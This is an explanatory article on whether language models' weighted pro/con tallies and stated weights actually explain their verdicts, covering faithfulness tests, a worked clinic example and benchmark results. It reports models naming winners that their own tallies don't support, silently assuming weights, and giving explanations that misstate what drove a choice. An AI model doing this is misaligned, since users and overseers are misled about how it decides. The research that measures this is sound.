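# Do a language model's weighted pros and cons match its verdict?

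## What is a weighted tally, and what would make it faithful?

A weighted tally is a list of factors for and against an option. Each factor has a score for how far it favours or opposes the option, and often a weight for how much it counts relative to the others. Committees use such lists to choose suppliers, and individuals use them to choose jobs. When a user asks a large language model for a decision, it will often list several factors with numbers beside them and then give a verdict, which can be a choice, a yes or no, or an overall grade. The list may not be the reason for the verdict, though most readers will assume it is, and they can't tell from the numbers alone.

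### The additive rule

In September 1772, Benjamin Franklin described how he made hard decisions in a letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who was considering a job offer. Franklin divided a sheet of paper into two columns, pro and con, and listed reasons in each over several days. He then estimated their weights and struck out reasons that balanced across the columns. He cancelled one reason against another if they seemed equal, or against two if it seemed as heavy as both together. He chose the side that still had reasons left.

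Striking out equal weights is subtraction, and the additive rule does the same subtraction with explicit numbers. Multiply each score by its weight, add the products, and decide by the total:

T = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s stands for a score and w for a weight. If scores run from negative (against) to positive (for), a total above zero favours the option and a total below zero opposes it. The distance of the total from the point at which the verdict would change is the margin.

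Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, study choices between two options using a simpler tally, in which one number per attribute replaces the separate score and weight. The model rates how decisive each of four attributes is, from 0 to 1. The researchers make the number positive if the attribute favours option A and negative if it favours B, then add up the four numbers. They count a sum of zero or more as a choice of A.

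The additive rule assumes that factors contribute independently. For example, a poor privacy record subtracts the same amount from the total whether the product is cheap or expensive. A buyer who rejects any product with a serious privacy fault is not following this rule, and in general no choice of weights will describe that buyer's decisions exactly.

### Before the verdict, after it, or in another conversation

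A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, and one token follows. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

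Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, write the logarithm of the same quantity as a sum. Each term depends only on the prompt and earlier tokens. Text can therefore influence only what comes after it, so a tally's position limits how much it can have influenced the decision.

A tally that comes before the verdict is part of the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The model generates its verdict with the tally as part of its input, so the tally can affect the verdict but doesn't have to. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reviews experiments in which Lanham and colleagues compared answers with and without the reasoning text. They found that models often have their answer before they generate any reasoning. In such cases, the model would have reached the same verdict without the tally.

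If the verdict comes first, the tally is a post-hoc explanation. Admoni and colleagues collect such explanations by showing a model the question and the answer it chose, then asking for reasons. A post-hoc tally cannot have caused the verdict. It can still correctly describe what did, but the model writes every number with the verdict already in its context, so it can easily produce numbers that suit the verdict.

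Researchers can also ask for the tally in a separate conversation. Freedman and Toni obtain their decisiveness scores this way, querying the same model again in a fresh context without asking it to choose. Agreement between the scores and the choice then cannot come from one text influencing the other. However, the model may treat the factors differently in the two conversations.

Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning before the part of the answer that users see, and they may reach a verdict there before writing the tally at the top of the visible answer. Asking for a tally may also change the verdict. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that prompting a model to explain its predictions changes how accurate they are.

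### An invented example

Suppose that a clinic asks a model whether to adopt a piece of scheduling software. The case is invented, and so are all its numbers. The model announces that it will use the additive rule with scores from −10 to +10, adopting if the total is above zero, and writes this tally:

| Factor | Weight | Score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 0.40 | +6 | +2.4 |
| Training | 0.25 | −4 | −1.0 |
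| Cost | 0.20 | −5 | −1.0 |
| Privacy | 0.15 | −8 | −1.2 |
| Total | 1.00 | | −0.8 |

The total is below zero, so the rule gives a rejection with a margin of 0.8. But the model's verdict is that the clinic should adopt the software.

Something has gone wrong, and there are three separate questions to ask about it.

A tally supports a verdict when applying the declared rule to the tally yields that verdict. The tally here does not support its verdict, and anyone can confirm this with the text and a calculator, without knowing anything about the model.

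One test of faithfulness is whether the stated weights match the revealed weights. The stated weights are the ones in the model's answer, here 0.40 for time saved and 0.15 for privacy. Researchers estimate the revealed weights by regression, as the ones that best predict the model's choices over many cases. A single answer about one clinic cannot show whether the two match, because many sets of weights are compatible with one choice.

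The model may have used the tally's numbers to reach its verdict, misused them, or reached "adopt" without being influenced by them. The text looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone has to intervene in the process, for instance by editing the tally before the model gives its verdict.

A good result on one of these questions does not guarantee a good result on the others. If the model wrote the same tally but concluded that the clinic should reject the software, the tally would support the verdict. Yet over several hundred similar decisions, the model might reject nearly every product with a poor privacy record and hardly respond to time saved. The weights of 0.15 for privacy and 0.40 for time saved would then badly misdescribe how it decides.

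The stated weights might also be accurate even though the tally has no effect on the verdict. Suppose a regression on the model's choices returns values close to the stated 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, but the model always gives its verdict before it writes the tally. The weights then describe the model's habits fairly, but the tally played no part in the decisions because it didn't exist when the model made them.

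A tally can also determine a verdict that it does not support. Suppose the model drops the minus sign on training when it adds up the tally, so it gets +1.2 instead of −0.8 and recommends adoption. If the score for time saved had been +2 rather than +6, the same faulty sum would have come to −0.4 and the model would have recommended rejection, so the numbers did determine the verdict, even though the arithmetic was wrong.

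### Faithful and plausible explanations

Most later work adopts the definitions of faithfulness and plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other.

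If just the score for time saved in the clinic's tally changed from +6 to +9, the total would become +0.4, the tally would support adoption, and the answer would be more plausible. But if the model wrote +9 only because its verdict was already adoption, the clinic would learn nothing more about how the model reached that verdict. The change would also remove the one visible sign of trouble, the mismatch between the total and the verdict.

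Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. More recently, Herrewijnen and colleagues cited two studies that give this worry some support. In those studies, people often found a model's explanations persuasive even when its prediction was wrong. They add that how persuasive an explanation is depends on the reader, since technical vocabulary may convince a lay reader while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning behind it.

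So asking people to rate explanations does not measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot know whether an explanation is faithful, since "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". They also reject human-written answer keys. An explanation method has to work for the model's errors as well as its successes, and an answer key biases the assessment towards what the model should have done. A tally that gives an absurdly low weight to patient privacy may be a faithful account of a bad decision.

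An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. The same paper describes an imagined system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the system because they learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

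No explanation can be perfectly faithful. An explanation approximates a process, so it loses information, and the two will diverge on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and range of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. This question suits tallies well, because four factors and four weights cannot reproduce a computation over billions of parameters, but it is reasonable to ask whether they come close enough for the decisions at hand.

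### Why most tests measure self-consistency

Researchers have devised many tests that carry the name of faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the tests measure something else, which they call self-consistency: agreement between what a model says about its decision and how it behaves. (The word has another meaning in the same field, where it stands for sampling several chains of thought and combining their answers. That is the sense in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*)

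Their case rests on how the tests work. In one, the experimenter inserts a word into the question, and the explanation fails if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the word. In another, the experimenter adds a hint that a certain answer is correct and checks whether a model that follows the hint reports doing so. In a third, the experimenter inserts a mistake into the chain of thought and checks whether the final answer changes. In each test, the experimenter changes some text and checks the text the model produces in response. None of the tests examines what happens inside the model in between, which is where the reasoning process in the definition of faithfulness takes place.

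Parcalabescu and Frank then ran eight such tests on 11 openly available models and five tasks, with 100 examples of each task. The results disagreed widely. On one task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the tests rated between 1% and 65% of the explanations from a single model, LLaMA 2-7b, as faithful. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 100% on some tests of its chains of thought on that task and 0% on others, because it hardly reacts to edits of any kind, which some tests count as faithful and others as unfaithful. Without a ground truth for faithfulness, we can't tell from these figures which test is right, or whether all are wrong, but they make it hard to believe that the tests all measure the same property.

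The authors' own measure goes a little deeper by estimating how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then comparing the two patterns. They still classify the result as self-consistency, because different internal computations can produce similar patterns. Admoni and colleagues later applied the idea on a much larger scale, to more than 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models. When they trained models to score better under one method of estimating word contributions, the gains did not transfer to another method, so even this kind of measure has no single standard. Scores also differed little between right and wrong answers, so a self-consistent explanation is no sign that the verdict is correct.

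Consistency does not establish faithfulness, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Suppose two models both write the clinic's tally and both conclude "reject". One reaches its verdict by multiplying and adding, while the other has learned from its training data that software with a privacy problem usually gets rejected, and that rejections usually come with this sort of tally. The two may agree in every case anyone tests. Inferring the process from the behaviour requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They identified it as a premise that existing evaluations rely on, without claiming it was true. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that it can be applied to language models, which may give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same prompt.

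Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. On that view, a clear failure on a self-consistency test counts against an explanation, but a pass is provisional because an untried edit might still expose an inconsistency.

If an edit to a model's reasoning is too weak to justify a new answer, the model is right to keep its old one, but a test that ignores the strength of the edit will mark it as inconsistent. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, graded the planted mistakes in an existing collection of altered chains of thought by how far each mistake interfered with the argument. More than half were too weak to call for a different answer. Numerical tallies have an advantage here, because the additive rule determines how much change is enough to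 alter the verdict. Moving the clinic's privacy score from −8 to −7 only brings the total to −0.65, so the verdict should not change.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judges an explanation's faithfulness by how well it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, rather than by what happens inside the model. In one unfaithful explanation it reports, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma where inaction would kill four men and action would kill four women. The model chose inaction and explained that, with the numbers equal, it follows a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to act. The observers were themselves language models, and about 7% of explanations from frontier models misled all of them, compared with about 15% from two small models.

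A clinic that wants to know how the model will treat the next product may care mostly about prediction. By Parcalabescu and Frank's standard, though, prediction still measures self-consistency, as do two of the questions about the tally. Asking whether the tally supports the verdict tests consistency within one answer, and asking whether stated weights match revealed weights tests consistency across many. Asking whether the tally helped to produce the verdict comes closer to testing faithfulness, because it concerns causes. But if an edit to the tally flips the verdict, that only shows that the tally's text had influence. It doesn't show where the numbers came from, and the model may have given privacy −8 for reasons that appear nowhere in the list.

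## How can one check whether the tally supports the verdict?

Checking whether a tally supports its verdict takes the most care before the scores are added up. A tally often doesn't specify the range of its scores, which direction counts as positive or what total the option needs. Anyone who decides these after reading the verdict can usually choose them so that the tally supports it.

### Recomputing the total

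The checker should therefore first write down the scale, the sign convention and the threshold. In the clinic example, the model's announcement already gives all three: scores run from −10 to +10, and a result above zero means adoption.

A tally can put the minus sign for a con in either the score or the weight, so signs need particular care. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), a language model grades answers against rubrics that contain 3,519 criteria with positive weights and 415 with negative ones. The negative criteria describe undesirable things, so a higher score on them means a larger penalty. For example, two positive criteria with weights of 10 and 5 and scores of 4 and 2 add 50, and a negative criterion with a weight of −10 and a score of 3 subtracts 30, which leaves 20. The clinic's tally puts the sign in the score instead. Putting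 it in both places, with a weight of −10 and a score of −3, would turn the penalty into a bonus and give a total of 80.

Freedman and Toni avoid the problem by setting the signs themselves, based on the visible attribute values of the two options. An attribute on which the options tie contributes nothing. This method works when the values are stated and everyone agrees which direction is better, as with price. It is harder to apply to an attribute like privacy, where the better direction may itself be a matter of judgement.

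The threshold has to cover a total of exactly zero, which the clinic's rule treats as a rejection. Exact ties can be common. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that an LLM judge (a language model used to grade texts) gave two responses identical scores in 67% of pairs. With four candidates, the top response tied with at least one other 99% of the time.

The checker then multiplies and adds the listed numbers, ignoring any total the model printed, and compares the result with the verdict. The clinic's tally fails because it totals −0.8 but the verdict is "adopt". If the model declares a different rule, such as one for combining arguments, the checker recomputes the result by that rule and compares it with the verdict in the same way.

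The margin is also worth recording, because dividing it by a factor's weight gives the change in that factor's score that would bring the total to zero. The total is most sensitive to the factor with the largest weight. For the clinic that is time saved, where a change of 2 points would be enough, compared with 3.2 for training, 4 for cost and 5.3 for privacy.

### Repeating the query

Whether a two-point error is likely depends on how much the scores move when the model answers the same question again. Suppose the checker repeats the query twenty times in fresh conversations and finds that each score varies with a standard deviation of one point, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the total is then

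√(0.40² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.53

If the variation follows a normal curve around −0.8, the total will come out above zero in about 7% of runs.

It is optimistic to assume that the scores vary independently. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading by language models, found that sub-scores from a single call reflect a common impression, known as a halo. If the clinic's four scores rose and fell together by the same amount, the standard deviation of the total would be one point, and its sign would flip in about 21% of runs.

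One has to compare each total with the verdict from the same run. If half the runs give +0.5 and "adopt", and the other half give −0.5 and "reject", every tally supports its verdict, and the problem is that the scores change from run to run. Comparing the average total with the most common verdict would hide this.

A model's verdicts can be quite steady when it is given the same case repeatedly. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested this with clinical cases. In one experiment, all ten models had a median decision entropy (a measure of how mixed the answers are) of zero on cases without refusals, so each model gave the same recommendation every time in at least half of those cases. This result doesn't show whether any factor scores behind the recommendations were equally steady.

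If the verdict is a choice between two options, half of the repeats should present them in the opposite order. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) asked models to compare a car they had recommended with an alternative listed by an online community. In 94 of 367 trials, Llama-8B chose the first car whichever order the two were in, and no single tally of the cars' merits could support both answers.

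Repeating the same call to a model measures the random variation in its scores but does not remove bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that averaging repeated calls makes scores more stable but no more accurate, and that two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. An upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, so all the repeats should use the same version of the model.

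### Finding the cause of a mismatch

A mismatch that persists across repeated trials can still have an innocent cause, the simplest being an arithmetic error. The scores and weights may describe the decision well even though the sum is wrong. A difference between the printed and recomputed totals suggests such an error, as in the earlier example of the dropped minus sign on training. The checker can return the tally with the correct total and ask the model for its verdict again. If the error caused the mismatch, the verdict should change to "reject". If the model keeps "adopt" and raises the score for time saved, the error probably didn't determine the verdict.

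Mixed scales are harder to spot. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a study of Korean writing, uses a 100-point rubric that combines error thresholds, categories and graded judgements. Its spelling criterion gives the full 10 points whenever errors stay below 1% of the words, and every LLM rating received all 10. The rubric adds these points to the ten available for creativity, which requires a quite different kind of judgement. In the clinic's case, the model might have scored privacy from −100 to +100 and everything else on the declared scale. Its −8 for privacy would then be a mild complaint worth −0.8 on the declared scale, and the total would be +0.28. Asking the model what −8 means and what the worst possible score would be can reveal whether it used different scales.

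Some mismatches come from the choice of factors. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, set out conditions that a list of criteria should satisfy before it is used to rank options. One is non-redundancy, which means that deleting any criterion would leave the list incomplete. The clinic's list may break this condition, because the model may have counted the expense of training staff under both training and cost. If the whole cost entry repeated the training entry, removing it would raise the total from −0.8 to +0.2, and adoption would be the right verdict after all.

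To test for overlap, the checker can change one fact, such as the price of the training course, and see how many scores move. A halo can look similar, since it moves scores together even when the factors have nothing in common. *LLM Judges as Raters* halved the halo in its test by scoring each dimension in a separate call, which offers a way to tell overlap from a halo. Double counting would remain, since each call would still include the price of the course.

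Greco and colleagues also require exhaustivity, which means that two options with the same scores on every criterion should be equally good. An omitted factor violates this condition. For example, the clinic's current supplier may be about to close, and the model may recommend adoption because the clinic needs a replacement, without listing that reason. The checker can write two versions of the case with the same four scores, one with the closure and one without. If the verdicts differ, the tally is missing a factor that affects the verdict.

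A veto is different because the factor is on the list but has more influence than its weight implies. If privacy stayed at −8 and the other three scores rose to +10, the clinic's total would be +7.3, and a model that still rejected the software would be treating privacy as a veto. In the clinic's actual case, the model recommended adoption despite a negative total, so the checker should look for a merit that overrides the other factors. Keeping time saved at +6 and lowering the other scores to −10 gives a total of −3.6. If the model still recommends adoption, time saved alone decides the verdict.

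A veto may be sensible policy. A clinic, for example, could have good reason to refuse any product that endangers patient records. But an undeclared veto misleads readers, because someone who sees a privacy weight of 0.15 will expect a cheap and convenient product to be approved. Omitted factors mislead in the same way. Undeclared vetoes and omitted factors will keep producing wrong predictions in later cases, while an arithmetic slip may never recur.

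The checker can't accept a diagnosis just because it makes the total match the verdict. Dropping the sign on training, rescaling privacy and deleting cost would each turn the clinic's total positive, and they can't all be the explanation. With four factors and a small margin, the checker can nearly always find some correction that fits. The checker can test a correction by writing it down, applying it to new cases and seeing whether the corrected totals match the verdicts there.

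### How often totals and verdicts disagree

No one seems to have published how often a model's weighted totals contradict its verdicts. The research on LLM judges is large, so such a figure may exist, but the closest known figures measure other things.

A printed total is worth checking even when the sum is easy, because a model can get the addition wrong. In *CoTAL* (Cohn, T S and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 graded pupils' written answers in science, computing and engineering. Without the paper's prompting method, it added up its own subscores incorrectly in 7 of 32 cases. The sample is small and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the rate is a poor guide to current models.

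Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, come closer to comparing a tally with a verdict, though without weights. They used 700 pairs of chatbot responses from MultiPref, a collection in which four people compare each pair, and showed them to two openly available models in both orders. For each pair, the model reported which response was more helpful, more truthful and less harmful, and then gave a verdict. Under the rule in the prompt, a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so there was no winner when the model judged each response better on a different criterion. Qwen3-8B named one anyway in 7 of 196 such cases, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B did so in none of 146.

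Those rates are low, but the task was easier than a weighted tally. The models had three comparisons to look at and nothing to multiply, and both had reasoning enabled, so they could work through the rule before answering.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure. Llama-3.1-70B scored responses one at a time on a five-point scale and also compared them in pairs, and its scores conflicted with its comparisons in 23.32% of pairs. The test did not include factor scores. It also counted a pair as a conflict when the scores tied but the comparison produced a winner, or the reverse, so some of the conflicts come from rounding. The rate fell to 14.89% when the researchers used a finer scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one.

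Other researchers have measured schematic adherence, the share of variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its own factor scores explain. This measure doesn't count individual contradictions.

### When the weights are not exact

Many tallies lack precise weights. A model may score four factors and label privacy "important", or a committee may agree on the factors and leave their relative importance open. One can still check such a tally if someone states which weights are allowed.

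The method is to find the lowest and highest totals that any permitted weights can produce:

T_low = the smallest value of w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ over all permitted weights

T_high = the largest value of the same sum

If both ends of the range are above zero, every permitted set of weights favours the option, and the tally supports adoption. The tally supports rejection if both ends are below zero, and neither verdict if the range includes zero.

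Suppose the clinic allows each weight to range from 0.10 to 0.50, as long as the four sum to 1. Giving every factor the minimum uses 0.40 and leaves 0.60 to distribute. The total is lowest when privacy, the factor with the worst score, gets as much of the 0.60 as its limit allows and cost, the next worst, gets the rest. It is highest when time saved, the factor with the best score, gets as much as allowed and training, the next best, gets the rest.

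| | Time saved | Training | Cost | Privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | +6 | −4 | −5 | −8 | |
| Weights for lowest total | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −5.3 |
| Weights for highest total | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.5 |

The range runs from −5.3 to +0.5, which includes zero, so a model that recommends either adoption or rejection here is making a claim the tally doesn't support.

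The tally doesn't yet support rejection, even though most of the range lies below zero and adoption wins only if time saved has a weight above 0.45, near the top of what the clinic allows. The share of the range below zero is not the probability that rejection is right. If the clinic's director cares most about time, the weights that favour adoption are the right ones to use. The range does show that the disagreement that matters is over how much weight to give time saved. If the clinic decides that this weight can't exceed 0.40, the highest total falls to −0.5 and the tally supports rejection.

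The same test helps with weights that look exact, since few people would defend the difference between 0.40 and 0.38. If each of the clinic's stated weights could be off by 0.05 in either direction, with the sum still 1, the total would lie between −1.55 and −0.05, and rejection would narrowly keep its support. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) extends the approach to uncertain scores, which also widen the range. With the original weights and each score uncertain by one point either way, the total lies between −1.8 and +0.2, and rejection loses its support.

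The idea comes from robust ordinal regression, a method of ranking options that Greco and colleagues developed. The method uses value functions, which turn an option's scores into an overall value. A weighted sum is a simple example. Greco and colleagues call one option necessarily preferred to another if it is at least as good under every value function compatible with what the decision-maker has said, and possibly preferred if it is at least as good under at least one. For a strict verdict, the test in this section also requires that the total not be zero.

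Greco and colleagues ask people to compare a few real or imagined options instead of setting limits on weights, because people may find it hard to see how a weight affects a ranking. The clinic's director, for example, might compare two products that match on training and cost. One scores three points higher on time saved, and the other scores three points higher on privacy. If the director prefers the more private one, privacy must weigh more than time saved under the additive rule. With the earlier limits still in place, the highest possible total for the scheduling software drops to −1.7, so the tally supports rejection even though nobody has named a weight.

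Without any comparisons, one option is necessarily preferred to another only when it is at least as good on every criterion. Each new comparison can settle more cases. Sometimes no additive function fits all the answers. The person may then have a veto or another rule in mind, or may have answered inconsistently.

Pan and colleagues tried a version of this on 80 of the MultiPref raters, using up to four earlier judgements from each person to limit the weights. They found compatible weights for 78 of the 80. The limits settled 110 more of the 4,847 comparisons. The rater had a clear overall preference in 106 of those, and 16 of the new verdicts (about 15%) went against it. The error rate was 0.7% for verdicts that needed no trade-off. A verdict supported by a few earlier judgements can therefore still differ from what the person would choose.

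### TradeoffBench and silent value completion

If the permitted weights leave a case open, a judge should either decline to name a winner or state the extra assumption it uses to pick one. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for a definite verdict given without stating that assumption. They apply the term only to the unsupported verdict and make no claim about the reasoning or intent behind it.

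One example compares two answers to a question about getting to a campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B picks one option and stays within twelve words. Each meets two of the four criteria. If the two criteria A meets have a weight of 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and if the weights are swapped, B wins by the same score. A rubric that lists the criteria without weights therefore can't determine which answer wins.

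The researchers built a benchmark called TradeoffBench to see what judges do in such cases. A program generated 700 small tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units, with several answers to each. It could check every answer against five pass-or-fail criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. This gave 4,200 pairs of answers. In 2,566 of them, one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In 289, the two answers were equal on every criterion, and in the other 1,345, each answer was better on at least one.

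In the main test, the judges received a list of five entries, one per criterion, showing whether only A passed, only B passed, or both had the same result. They did not see the answers or the names of the criteria. The prompt included the strict rule, along with instructions to declare conflicting cases undetermined and not to use weights, priorities or majority voting. Because the prompt already contained the correct scores, a wrong verdict could not come from misreading an answer.

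Six openly available models took the test without reasoning. All of them gave the right verdict on every pair without a conflict. On the 1,345 conflicts, they named unsupported winners at very different rates:

| Judge | Unsupported winners | Rate | Same answer chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 | 81.1% | 176 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 | 25.7% | 72 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 | 22.4% | 165 |
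| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 | 17.6% | 62 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 | 10.4% | 102 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 | 8.9% | 0 |

For the last column, the researchers swapped A and B and ran the comparison again. Of the 2,233 unsupported winners in the original order, the models chose only 577 again after the swap. In 766 pairs, GLM-4-9B chose the answer labelled A both times. Mistral-Small-24B named a winner only when the answer ahead on more criteria was also labelled A, so none of its choices stayed the same after the swap.

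All 577 stable choices went to the answer that was ahead on more criteria, as they would under majority voting, which the prompt had banned. There were no stable choices in the 518 conflicts where each answer was ahead on the same number of criteria. Majority voting amounts to giving every criterion the same weight, which nothing in the prompt justified. An answer that is ahead on four criteria and behind on a fifth leads by 0.60 under equal weights, but it trails by 0.20 if the fifth has a weight of 0.60 and the others have 0.10 each.

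Majority voting fits the stable choices of all five models that made any, but another process could produce the same choices, and Pan and colleagues don't claim that the models count votes internally. The 577 choices include only verdicts that survived a swap, and many concern the same pairs, so they are not 577 independent observations. The researchers also tried simpler rules, such as following the last criterion on which the answers differ. That rule matched every stable choice of three models but failed for Phi-4-14B and GLM-4-9B.

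Reasoning nearly removed the problem when the scores were supplied. The researchers tested all 243 possible lists of five entries in three formats, both orders and three random seeds. Three models with reasoning enabled made 9,720 judgements of conflicting cases and broke the rule twice. Qwen3-8B missed an entry that favoured B, and EXAONE-4.0-32B identified a four-to-one conflict but still gave the win to the majority. All 3,402 of the models' judgements of cases without a conflict were correct, so they weren't just withholding every verdict.

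With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B named unsupported winners in 79% of conflicts when the tally's entries were words, 28% when they were signed numbers and 8% when they were in a table, even though the content was the same each time. A result from one format therefore can't be assumed to hold for another without testing.

Real users rarely supply perfect scores, so the researchers also gave judges the full text of the answers. They showed each of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for a total of 400 presentations. With the strict rule in the prompt and reasoning enabled, Qwen3-8B named a winner in 84 of them and Qwen3.8-27B in 31. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, did so in none.

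The researchers then asked GPT-6.1 Sol for the five comparisons and an overall assessment, without stating how to settle conflicts. It could still answer that a case was undetermined. This time it named a winner in 176 of the 400 presentations, even though its own comparisons conflicted in every one. It left out the assumption that would justify the choice in 119 of those 176 cases (29.8% of the 400), stated one in 52, and was ambiguous in 5. In 52 of the 119 cases with no stated assumption, it gave no explanation beyond the comparisons and the verdict.

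GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner more often when one side had a larger majority of the criteria. It did so in 5% of conflicts with one criterion on each side, 66% of those with two against one and 96% of those with four against one. Whenever it named a winner in a conflict with a majority, it chose the side with more criteria.

Someone who asks which answer is better overall presumably wants a choice, and four advantages against one is arguably a reasonable basis for it. Pan and colleagues accept a majority choice if the judge declares it. They object when a user reads five comparisons and a winner but can't see that equal weighting decided the result, because the one lost criterion might have been correctness. The experiment doesn't show that the strict rule alone reduced 176 winners to none, because the researchers changed the output format along with the instructions. The 29.8% comes from one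 frontier model on artificial tasks, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Supported verdicts can still be wrong

Stating the assumption about the weights makes a verdict checkable, and the range test shows which further comparisons that assumption settles. Pan and colleagues applied the test to HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare chatbots on four criteria and pick an overall winner. The strict rule settled 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. The researchers then required each weight to lie between 0.20 and 0.40. Under this limit, a chatbot that won three criteria and lost one was the winner, because it would still lead by 0.20 even if the criterion it lost had a weight of 0.40. A chatbot that won two, lost one and tied on the fourth was not, because its lead could shrink to zero.

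These limits settled another 756 comparisons and raised coverage to 80.5%. The declared weights fully supported the new verdicts, but where the person had picked a winner, 3.9% of the new verdicts contradicted that choice, compared with 0.9% under the strict rule.

The scores can also be at fault, even when the tally supports the verdict. When four MultiPref raters all agreed on which criteria favoured which response and the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1 Sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations under the strict rule. In all 16, the model's own comparisons contained no conflict, so its tally supported its verdict, but it had scored the responses differently from the raters.

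People's tallies have the same weakness when they use other people's scores. The researchers took 2,707 cases in which a MultiPref rater had an overall preference, and applied the strict rule to each. The result contradicted the rater's preference in 16 cases when they used the rater's own scores, and in 780 when they used the average scores of the three other people who rated the same pair.

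## How well do a model's own scores explain its overall verdicts?

Many rubrics list criteria but give no rule for combining them, and without a declared rule a verdict can't contradict the tally. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the rule from the judge's own output. Its measure, schematic adherence, is calculated by regression over a large set of judgements, each with factor scores and an overall verdict.

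### The regression

The researchers start by fitting a linear model:

oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + β₂fᵢ₂ + … + βₖfᵢₖ + εᵢ

Here oᵢ is the verdict in judgement i, expressed as a number, and fᵢ₁ to fᵢₖ are the k factor scores. The regression's constant β₀ and weights β₁ to βₖ are the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors εᵢ. Apart from the constant and the error, the equation is the additive rule with fitted weights.

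They then fit a polynomial model, which adds the square of every score and the product of every pair of scores:

oᵢ = β₀ + Σ βⱼfᵢⱼ + Σ βⱼⱼfᵢⱼ² + Σ βⱼₗfᵢⱼfᵢₗ + εᵢ

The squares let a factor count for more at one end of its scale than at the other. The products let one factor count for less when another is low, which can approximate a mild veto. With five factors, this means fitting 20 weights instead of 5.

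Each model gets an R², the share of variation it explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

where ôᵢ is the verdict the model predicts and ō is the average verdict. An R² of 1 means that the factor scores predict every verdict exactly, and 0 means that they do no better than guessing the average each time. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two values. In practice that is always the polynomial one, because the polynomial model can reproduce the linear model by setting its extra weights to zero.

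### Four judges on Arena-Hard Auto

Feuer and colleagues tested the measure on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The judge compares each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, which in most runs was an early GPT-4. The researchers prompt the judge to compare the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then consider how much each should count for the task, and finish with one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The judge gives all six judgements in a single response, and the researchers convert them to numbers from 1 to 5.

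| Judge | Linear R² | Polynomial R² (schematic adherence) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 |

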